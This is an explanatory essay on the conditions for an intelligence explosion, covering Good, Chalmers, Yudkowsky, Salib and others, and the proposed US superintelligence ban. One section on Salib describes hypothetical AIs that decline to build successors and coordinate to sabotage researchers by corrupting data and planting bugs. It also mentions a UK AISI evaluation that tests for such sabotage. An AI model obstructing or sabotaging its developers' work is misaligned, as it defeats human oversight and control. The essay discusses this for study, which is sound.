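# What an intelligence explosion requires: human-level AI, self-understanding and successful self-improvement

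## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its three conditions

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-driven rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) to far above the human level. In the usual picture, AI systems take over the work of designing AI and improve themselves or build more capable successors, and the improved systems are better at making further improvements. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The idea of an intelligence explosion began as a weaker claim than the one people often imply, that one would simply follow once there is human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

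### Good's argument

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its classic form. Good, a British statistician, reasons in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every human at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
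4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 needs two more assumptions. Suppose that people design the first ultraintelligent machine, M0, and it is the best they can do. M0 is a better designer than they are, so it can presumably produce a better machine, M1. But for M1 to produce a still better machine, M2, it must be better than M0 at designing machines in particular, and there must be room for improvement above M1. Good states neither assumption in the argument. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) remarks that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text and writes it out as a chain in which each AI creates one better at AI research than itself. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had considered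 whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that it has none, but he gave no reason.

The argument also assumes that a machine that could design a better one would do so. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

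Step 1 assumes a machine that is already far better than every human at designing machines. A machine that only equalled a good engineer would not meet this definition, so steps 1 to 4 would not apply to it. Good recognised that human-level machines were a separate matter. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could, for twice the money, build an ultraintelligent one.

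That is a guess about engineering costs, and the 1962 essay shows where it comes from. Good supposes there that building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard is the hard part, that one with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and that spending a further small percentage would produce "the baby Newton and better". Good seems to assume that a bigger artificial brain is a cleverer one, but adds in a footnote that beyond a certain number of neurons a brain might run into insuperable problems of organisation. In the same essay Good predicted all this for 1978, and in 1965 still thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. The failed dates do not affect the logic of steps 1 to 3, but they are a reason to put little weight on the guess about doubling the cost, which is the same kind of judgement.

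An earlier version of the argument starts with a less capable machine. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagines building a machine that is merely "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and putting it to work on designing a better one. At that point, he says, an explosion "will clearly occur". If "good enough" means able to design a machine better than itself, Good is assuming the first step of the process. None of the three texts contains an argument that a human-level machine would lead to an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later tried to supply one, with explicit premises.

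### Three conditions

Good's 1962 essay includes a detail missing from the famous version. He writes that once a machine has the gifts of a Newton, we could educate it, "teach it its own construction" and only then ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. This sequence suggests three conditions for an intelligence explosion. The machine must reach the level of a gifted human, it must learn how it works, and its design must succeed.

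Human-level AI is a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, including AI research. Self-understanding means that the system knows enough about how its abilities arise to predict what a change to it would do. An AI could have a complete copy of its own files and still not know which change would make it reason better. Successful self-improvement means that the changes work when a person or an AI makes them.

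Successful self-improvement covers two conditions that are often confused. The first is that a system makes a single improvement to itself. The second is that it makes a series of improvements that compound, with one making the next larger or quicker. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates the difference in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) with a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. Some compilers also make the code run faster, and Yampolskiy imagines applying one of these to its own code. The first pass might yield a gain of 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. These figures are illustrative, but shrinking gains are plausible because the faster compiler still looks for the same inefficiencies as before. The first two passes make it about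 24% faster in total, but they don't produce an explosion because the improvements don't compound.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes a software-driven intelligence explosion from the feedback loop in today's AI research. Companies already report that AI speeds up their own research, so some version of the loop is running. An explosion would require a loop strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if neither computing capacity nor the number of human researchers grew.

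A condition can be necessary for a result without being sufficient, as oxygen is for fire. The popular claim is that human-level AI is sufficient for an intelligence explosion, meaning that one must follow once such AI exists. If an explosion also requires self-understanding and successful, compounding self-improvement, the claim fails unless human-level AI brings both with it. A defender can say that it does, since a machine that can do most intellectual work can presumably study itself and do AI research. But the ability to do AI research doesn't guarantee that the research will succeed, or keep succeeding. Even the three conditions together are sufficient only if nothing intervenes, such as a ban or the machine having no inclination to do the work.

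A conclusion that needs several conditions is no more probable than the least probable of them. Suppose that the chance of human-level AI is 90%, of self-understanding 60%, and of successful self-improvement 30%. The chance of all three together cannot exceed 30%, because all three hold only if self-improvement succeeds. It reaches 30% only if self-improvement never succeeds without the other two. If the three were independent, it would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 16%. The physicist Michael Nielsen has multiplied probabilities in this way for the whole chain of conditions.

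This cap applies only to necessary conditions, and it is disputed whether self-understanding is one. An AI might try many changes and keep those that test better, without knowing why they work. Good made a related point in 1959, that it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. But Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that introspection, by which they mean a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation, is a candidate necessary condition for complete autonomous self-improvement. Their claim is about a formal setting in which the program must do the whole job itself, so it does not rule out partial improvement with outside help. It is also uncertain whether human-level intelligence is the right threshold. Yampolskiy speculates that the minimum intelligence for starting the process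 is about that of a human, but does not exclude a system below it.

### Seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, defines a "seed AI" as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He warns against taking the name to mean something small that grows by itself. He argues that real recursive self-improvement appears only after the AI has general intelligence and a considerable understanding of how its parts produce its abilities, and describes it as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

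Yudkowsky also distinguishes four levels of self-understanding. At the first, the AI can rewrite code without changing what the code does, as a compiler can. At the second, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can recognize that two different programs do the same job. At the third, it can connect a measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly a useful concept comes up, with the algorithm responsible, and can therefore invent and test new algorithms. At the fourth, it understands how intelligence in general relates to its own thought processes, and how those relate to its source code and stored data. Even then, Yudkowsky adds, the ability to invent a new component does not guarantee that the component is better than the old one, so self-understanding does not guarantee successful self-improvement. Self-improvement may also stall after an initial success, because a more intelligent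 AI may improve one of its components a second time without gaining enough to do so a third time.

### What an AI would have to change

Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that programmers assemble from parts, each with a purpose that one could in principle learn by reading the code. Today's leading systems are made differently. A large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, is a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write a training program that sets the weights, rather than choosing them by hand. The program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a vast body of text. Further rounds of training use examples of good answers, or reward the model for attempts that pass some check, such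 as a correct solution to a mathematical problem. After that, the weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model. The model's abilities are encoded in its weights, but a list of the weights does not explain those abilities.

A model that carries out long tasks also needs ordinary software around it. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness, which consists of the workflows, memory, tools and controls that determine when to call the model and what to do with its output. The model and harness together make up an AI agent, so "improving itself" can mean changing the model or any part of the harness.

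- The weights. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and further training on these alters the weights.
- The surrounding code. An agent can rewrite its own instructions, tools or workflow, and the change takes effect on the next run with no new training.
- The training method. This covers the design of the network, the choice of data and the rule for adjusting the weights. As Ord notes, researchers used AI to find better rules of this last kind as early as 2016. A change here does nothing for the model that proposes it and shows up only in a successor.
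- The chips. A better processor lets the same budget train or run a larger model, but somebody has to manufacture it first.

People also use the word "self-improvement" more broadly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds it applied even to a model that revises a draft answer, which doesn't change the model itself. The "self" can also include more than one program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human researchers and automated tests can together form a self-improvement loop, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

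Buying more of the same hardware does not count as self-improvement. Yampolskiy argues that a system that acquires extra memory performs better but is no better at improving itself, whereas one that engineers a faster kind of memory might be. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, for a combined growth of roughly 11-fold a year. Excluding the growth in spending, which only buys more hardware, leaves 4.5-fold, and this is the part where an AI's ideas could make a direct difference.

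### Three levels of self-change

Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels. Self-modification alters a program without making it better, as when some computer viruses rewrite their code to escape detection. Self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method. A genetic algorithm, for example, breeds and selects candidate solutions against a set measure of quality, and its progress slows after the easy gains. Recursive self-improvement changes the method itself, so that the system "gets better at getting better".

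Liu and colleagues offer a notation that makes the difference between the upper two levels plain:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Fₖ)

X is whatever is being improved, F is the feedback on how well X did, and I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The subscript k counts the rounds. If I stays the same from round to round, the system is improving within a fixed method, however good X becomes, but if I itself improves, the improvement is recursive. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction, between an agent whose updating procedure is fixed and one that revises the procedure from experience.

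Yampolskiy also defines the top level as one where, in theory, a system escapes diminishing returns and its improvements grow more substantial with time. This property is better treated separately. A system could rework its own improver a hundred times and gain less each time, so finding a system at the top level would not show that an explosion was under way. Compounding may not even need a new improver. On Yudkowsky's account, human culture grew exponentially while human brains stayed essentially constant, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire. One could reply that the knowledge is part of the improver, and where to draw that line is partly a matter of choice.

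In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues placed virtually all current language models and agents at the middle level and found no deployed system that had convincingly reached the top level. Better performance alone would not show that a system had reached it because, as Liu and colleagues observe, a process can keep producing better agents without changing its own rules for updating them. The telling test would be to give the old and new improvers the same starting agent and computing budget, then compare the agents they produce.

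## Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

In Good's writings, only a guess about engineering costs connects a human-level machine with an ultraintelligent one. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replaces the guess with an argument whose premises a critic can attack one at a time. It uses three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
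- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

By this standard human-level AI need only match an average person, whereas Good's 1962 essay starts from the gifts of a Newton. The argument runs:

1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
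3. If there is AI+, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. These definitions are deliberately cautious, so the conclusion could be true without anything as sudden as an explosion. To argue for a more rapid rise, he also assumes that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than a brain.

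A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A law against building AI+ is a defeater, but an inability to build it is not. If nobody can build AI+, premise 2 is false. If the definition instead covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument's conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it.

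Two arguments support premise 1. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside whether such a machine would be conscious. In 2010 he thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

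### Extendible methods

Chalmers's argument for premise 2 relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. It follows from this definition that if an extendible method produces human-level AI, engineers will soon be able to extend it, and doing so will give them AI+. The argument therefore depends on whether the first human-level AI will come from such a method.

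Chalmers expects human-level AI to come from an extendible method. Programmers can improve almost any program, and with machine learning they can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's language models come from machine learning, and engineers have already extended that method many times. This is good evidence that they can extend it again, though not proof. A method that has been extendible for years can stop being so, and premise 2 requires it to be extendible when it reaches the human level.

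Brain emulation shows how the premise could fail. Suppose engineers scan a physicist's brain and simulate it neuron by neuron. The first copy is crude and reasons worse than the physicist. Better scanning and a finer simulation improve the copy until it reasons exactly as well as the original. Further work on accuracy can't improve it, because it has no errors left to remove. The engineers have human-level AI, but their method can't produce anything more intelligent. Chalmers points out that ordinary reproduction is similar, since it creates human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way of producing geniuses.

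Chalmers answers that emulations would help people find an extendible method. Engineers could run them faster than a brain or in large groups, experiment on them, or modify them. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so speed alone doesn't produce AI+, but an emulated physicist running a hundred times faster could do a century's thinking in a year. This answer is plausible, but the step from AI to AI+ now depends on a research programme succeeding, which human-level AI doesn't guarantee.

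Chalmers finds two other sceptical positions not very plausible: that human intelligence is at or near a peak, and that people's ability to create intelligence happens to stop exactly at their own level. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the article, he adds that premise 2 requires only a small, finite extension of the method, enough to get from AI to AI+. He is answering the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that no method is extendible without limit.

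People extend the method in premise 2, so this step requires no self-improvement by a machine and no self-understanding. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, disputed the point about understanding, arguing that nobody could design a more than human intelligence without complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers replies that brute-force emulation could reach human level with little theory, and that machine learning and artificial evolution may take a route very different from human thought. The reply is convincing for machine learning, where engineers already produce abilities they cannot explain, but weaker for emulation. A team can copy a brain without understanding it, but to improve on the copy, they would need to know which changes would help, or at least have a good way to search for them.

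### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 states Good's repetition as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is created by AIₙ and is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ. If every system in the series can produce the next one, the series eventually reaches AI++.

The assumption that keeps the series going is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his formal version, G(x) measures how capable a system x is, and G′(x) is the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates. The thesis holds if, whenever a is more capable than b,

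G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

If human ability is 100 and the best machine people can build is at 110, then δ, treated as a ratio, is 1.1. By the thesis, because that machine is 1.1 times as capable as its makers, it can build something at least 1.1 times as good as the best they could build, so its successor can reach at least 121. The next machine can reach 133, and so on. If AI++ means a hundred times human ability, a figure Chalmers uses for illustration, the series reaches that level in 49 generations.

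The thesis is the premise that Chalmers thinks an opponent should attack. He describes a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine still builds a better one, as Good said it would, but intelligence rises little overall.

| Generation | Ability if every gain is 10% | Ability if each gain is half the last |
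|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

The halving series never passes 121.4, however long it runs, and faster generations would not raise that limit. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which the first generation takes two years and each new machine works twice as fast as the last, so that infinitely many generations fit into four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). With halving gains, all those generations together would leave intelligence about 21% above the human level. The machines would not be superintelligent in Chalmers's sense, but they would be extremely fast, and he reasonably says that great speed with a modest gain in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion.

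Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If each generation's gain were 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), ability would grow without limit, but it would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach a hundred times human ability. So even if machine intelligence has no ceiling, as Good thought likely, an explosion may not follow. The gains also have to stay large enough to reach superintelligence in a modest number of generations.

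McDermott objected that the logic is flawed because a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers answers that the argument stipulates a fixed minimum increase, δ, for every generation. This meets the formal objection, since a series with a fixed minimum increase cannot level off that way. But it gives no reason to believe that real machines would achieve the minimum each time, which still depends on the proportionality thesis.

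Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He also points to the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, which he considers small but which enabled Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. But Turing relied on mathematics and engineering that many others had developed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of intelligence. It also compares two designers facing the same problem, whereas later machines in the series would face harder problems because their predecessors would already have used the easier ideas. The philosopher David Thorstad has since made such diminishing returns central to a case against the intelligence explosion.

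Whether the thesis is true also depends on the scale of measurement. On the scale above, a steady 10% increase takes ability from 100 to 110 to 121. If the same machines are scored by the base-10 logarithms of these figures, their abilities are 2.000, 2.041 and 2.083. Each generation then adds the same amount, which is a falling percentage of the total. Chalmers accepts that an argument which works on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, and limits his claim to scales that fit our ordinary sense of how far apart two minds are. That standard is vague for a numerical claim, but the vagueness is also a problem for sceptics, since "diminishing returns" must be measured on some scale too.

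For Chalmers's argument to work, the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, over perhaps a hundred generations. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it still requires a long run of successes. Premises 2 and 3 therefore depend mainly on whether self-improvement succeeds, and in particular on whether the improvements compound.

### Structural and correlation obstacles

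Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion might fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. The structural obstacles concern whether any ability can amplify itself. Intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level, people may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or improvements may bring diminishing returns. He considers diminishing returns the most serious. An upper limit just above us would be a coincidence, he argues, since nothing would have made evolution stop there. A process of small improvements might also get stuck at a design that no small change improves, though a designer, unlike evolution, can switch to a very different design.

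Intelligence may also be a poor guide to design ability. A machine could surpass everyone at proving theorems and still be mediocre at choosing which training experiment to run. In that case, more intelligence would not bring proportionately more ability to build intelligence, and the thesis would fail even without diminishing returns. Chalmers avoids this problem by dropping the word "intelligence" and looking for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and it can build a better one still, programming ability could explode whatever else the machine is like.

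An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if it didn't also bring ability in science, politics or war. Chalmers calls this the correlation obstacle, and he regards the strength of the correlations between these abilities as an open question. He notes that they need not be direct, because an excellent designer that was no good at medicine might still design a system that was good at it.

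An intelligence explosion may not require human-level AI if what counts is a self-amplifying ability. Chalmers says the process could in principle begin with a system far below human level overall, provided that it could improve itself or design a better successor. He adds that people are the clearest example of a system able to amplify intelligence, and that it isn't obvious whether anything less intelligent could do so.

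### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

The manifestation obstacles are defeaters, which could keep a machine from building a better one even if it had the ability. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely of all. People might lose the inclination to go on. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they would halt development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. The office says neither has taken meaningful steps to honour that promise. An AI+ might also be disinclined to continue, either by design or because it concludes that a successor would be against its interests.

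In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, develops this last possibility. He starts from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people. A highly capable system can have any goal, good or bad. Almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. Nobody has a reliable way to align such a system, that is, to give it goals that match its maker's. Salib observes that the argument works just as well when the maker is itself an AI. When he writes that an AI "wants" or "fears" something, he is describing how a goal-directed system would act.

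Suppose that an AI built to make paper clips trains a more capable successor. If its goal is to maximise the number of clips it makes itself, and it copies that goal into the successor, each will try to maximise its own output and the two will compete for metal. Tying both to a single reward signal does not solve the problem, because a system can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward in training. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although it needed only half of them. Similarly, the first paper-clip machine might have learned to value bending metal, and its successor might learn to value casting it. The successor would make more clips, but by the first machine's values it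 would be a dangerous failure. The same could happen if the machine retrained itself.

Whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger from a more capable successor, and aligning that successor. An AI that learned alignment first would never need to stop, while one that learned self-improvement first would improve until it recognised the danger, then pause. Salib thinks recognition will come first, self-improvement second and alignment last, in order of difficulty. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly the human level, the point at which the explosion is popularly claimed to start.

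One reply is that the AI may solve alignment. Salib accepts that it would then continue improving itself, so his argument implies a delay of unknown length. An AI might not need a general solution, because it could make only changes that leave its goals alone, such as running on faster hardware. Salib answers that this might require it to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that great speed could itself alter its priorities. The factory objection does not apply to software that runs the same model with less compute. But such changes mostly increase speed, and the proportionality thesis requires gains in design ability.

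Salib imagines an AI that can tell that a change will make it more capable but cannot tell what the change will do to its goals. He does not discuss how self-understanding would weaken this defeater. An AI that understood itself well enough to predict both effects would have much less reason to hold back, while one that improved itself by blind trial would have the most to worry about. Taking small steps would not protect it because, as Salib points out in a shorter version of the paper, a successor whose goals had drifted would want to keep its new goals, not return to the old ones.

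A second reply is that an AI may not value its own survival. By itself, this does not answer Salib's argument, which is about the AI's goals. A machine that is indifferent to its own existence but whose goal is to bend metal would still have reason to prevent a successor that casts metal instead. The reply is stronger for a system that has no lasting goals of its own and only carries out the task it receives. If the task is to train a better model, such a system has no reason to refuse. Salib calls systems without a model of their own goals tools, and excludes them from the argument. He concedes that people might use such tools to improve AI, and considers that a serious danger. This is a large concession, because an intelligence explosion does not require the machines involved to have it as a goal.

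People can direct a machine to work on its successor, whether or not it would do so unprompted, and competition gives them a motive. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research. Salib was writing when GPT-4 was a leading model and, in his judgement, not yet very good at machine learning research. Models now help to build their successors, and a plateau would require them to refuse or obstruct that work.

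Salib thinks they might. The first AIs capable of self-improvement would be few, and could perhaps coordinate by showing one another their code. They could then corrupt researchers' data or plant bugs in their programs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests for similar sabotage. The evaluators cast a model as a research assistant inside an AI company and ask it to help with tasks such as changing a model's values or reducing its tendency towards self-preservation. Models sometimes refused to teach other models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, but this seems to reflect concern for pupils rather than fear of a rival AI. A developer can also retrain a model that refuses, or use a different one.

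Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that has lasting goals of its own and enough independence to act on them. Even then, as Chalmers notes, a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent successors could set off the explosion if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might be able to restrain it.

### Prohibition

Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of resources. Chalmers says that most feedback loops in nature run out of something they need, such as energy, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He classes "active prevention" by legal, financial or military means as a motivational defeater, since it happens only if somebody wants to prevent the work. But a ban could also be classed as situational, because it is an unfavourable circumstance for a company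 or an AI that would otherwise have gone ahead.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, but it has not become law. Which step of Chalmers's argument it would block depends on its definitions. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would rule out human-level AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Under that wording, a machine that only equalled people might be legal, and the ban would block the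 step from AI to AI+.

The bill also prohibits any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a provision aimed at the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. Reason reports that the first of the six listed characteristics is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with this capacity, even for use inside a company. Another is a system's capacity to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These clauses would apply at any level of intelligence, so they would also block the route to superintelligence that Chalmers leaves open from below the human level.

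They may cover too much. Reason, which is critical of the bill, points out that the sponsors say today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own account, then, the ban would cover systems already in use. The bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, which would have to define the term. The drafters would need to decide, for instance, whether an engineer who uses a model to write training code is taking part in recursive self-improvement.

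Separately from the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. As algorithms improve, more capable systems can be trained below a fixed threshold. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match the ability of a system at the threshold with one twenty-seventh of the computation, or about 4 × 10²³ operations. The bans on capabilities do not have this weakness, but enforcing them requires detecting the capability in time.

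A national ban also leaves developers in other countries free to continue. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that the government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. President Trump used the same reasoning in the week the bill appeared, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a British bill with a similar aim.

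Diminishing returns would slow every developer regardless of motive or country, but a ban works only if it stops every developer able to continue, for as long as they are able. Chalmers doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. His conclusion allows centuries for superintelligence to arrive, so a worldwide ban that collapsed after thirty years would still leave time for it.

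## Why human intelligence has not redesigned itself

Humans, the only known case of human-level intelligence, have existed for at least 200,000 years. They have invented writing, science and computers, but they have not redesigned their own brains. Some writers take this as evidence that a human-level AI would also fail to redesign itself. Others reply that a brain is much harder to work on than software.

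### DNA as source code

Yampolskiy points out that programmers already have access to their own source code, because their DNA contains instructions for building their brains. But they don't understand how DNA produces their intelligence, so human-level ability may be too low for self-understanding. Improving the code would be even harder, and upbringing complicates the task because a brain's abilities also depend on what it learns. Yampolskiy calls the obstacle a "complexity barrier" and says it isn't obvious how far above human level an AI would have to be to start overcoming it.

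Greater intelligence might not be enough for a system to understand itself. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and Yampolskiy suggests that any system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. As a system improves, the intelligence it needs to understand itself may grow faster than the intelligence it has. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. For example, an AI might start with 50% more intelligence than it needs to understand itself. If its intelligence grew by 10% a generation and the requirement by 20%, it would stop understanding itself in the fifth generation. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

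The comparison between DNA and source code is loose. DNA directs the growth of a brain but does not record the connections that experience later forms, so it is more like the program that trains a language model than the trained model. People have also had only about two decades to study their "source code", since researchers completed the first nearly full sequence of the human genome in 2003. The genome's length is one difficulty, and complexity is another. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* notes that many people can't handle the complexity of even a worm's brain.

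### Walsh on the human level

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that there is no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth would follow. He placed human intelligence on a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human, and asked whether a machine would have to exceed an average person or the cleverest who ever lived. Some defenders of the tipping point say that people are special because only they can design new intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes the conclusion that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start runaway growth. He allowed that there may be a tipping point at some other level.

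In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) placed his earlier remark about DNA alongside Walsh's claim, then gave a reason to think the human level is special after all. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This reason is weak because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, yet it can't design a better laptop unless somebody gives it a program that can. Self-improvement requires finding the right program in a reasonable time, and the thesis covers only what a machine could eventually compute.

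Walsh puts more weight on the difference between being good at a task and being able to improve at it. People find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to become better learners in general. Average performance on IQ tests has risen only slowly over the past century, and Walsh says that raising one's own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago. He also wrote in 2016 that better speech recognition had not improved the learning algorithms behind it. Programming is different because a model that gets better at it also gets better at part of the work of building models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's developers moved from writing code by hand to using agents that can write entire files.

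Yampolskiy considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, but he replies that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. Like Good's argument, his reply assumes a machine that is already superintelligent. To judge what a human-level machine could do, one should consider both what researchers have achieved with AI and what they have failed to do with brains.

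### Civilisation as the improver

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, used the human case differently in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that no single human brain has designed an intelligence greater than its own. If anything does, it will be civilisation as a whole, which relies more on books, mathematics, computers and the internet than on biological brains. Chollet infers that a superhuman AI produced by civilisation would be like a person in this respect, unable to build something greater than itself but able to contribute to civilisation's gradual improvement.

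The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took a similar view in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, which the New Yorker published in March 2021. He argues that recursive self-improvement happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole", not in individuals. On this view a brilliant person can't become more brilliant just by thinking, and an equally capable machine couldn't either. *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay that disputes Chiang's conclusion, mostly accepts this claim about civilisation.

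Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute.

Chollet argues that intelligence is always specialised and depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment, so nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of the world, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot. Human brains evolved on Earth and still work on the Moon. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, started with only the rules of Go and was far better than any human player after three days of playing against itself.

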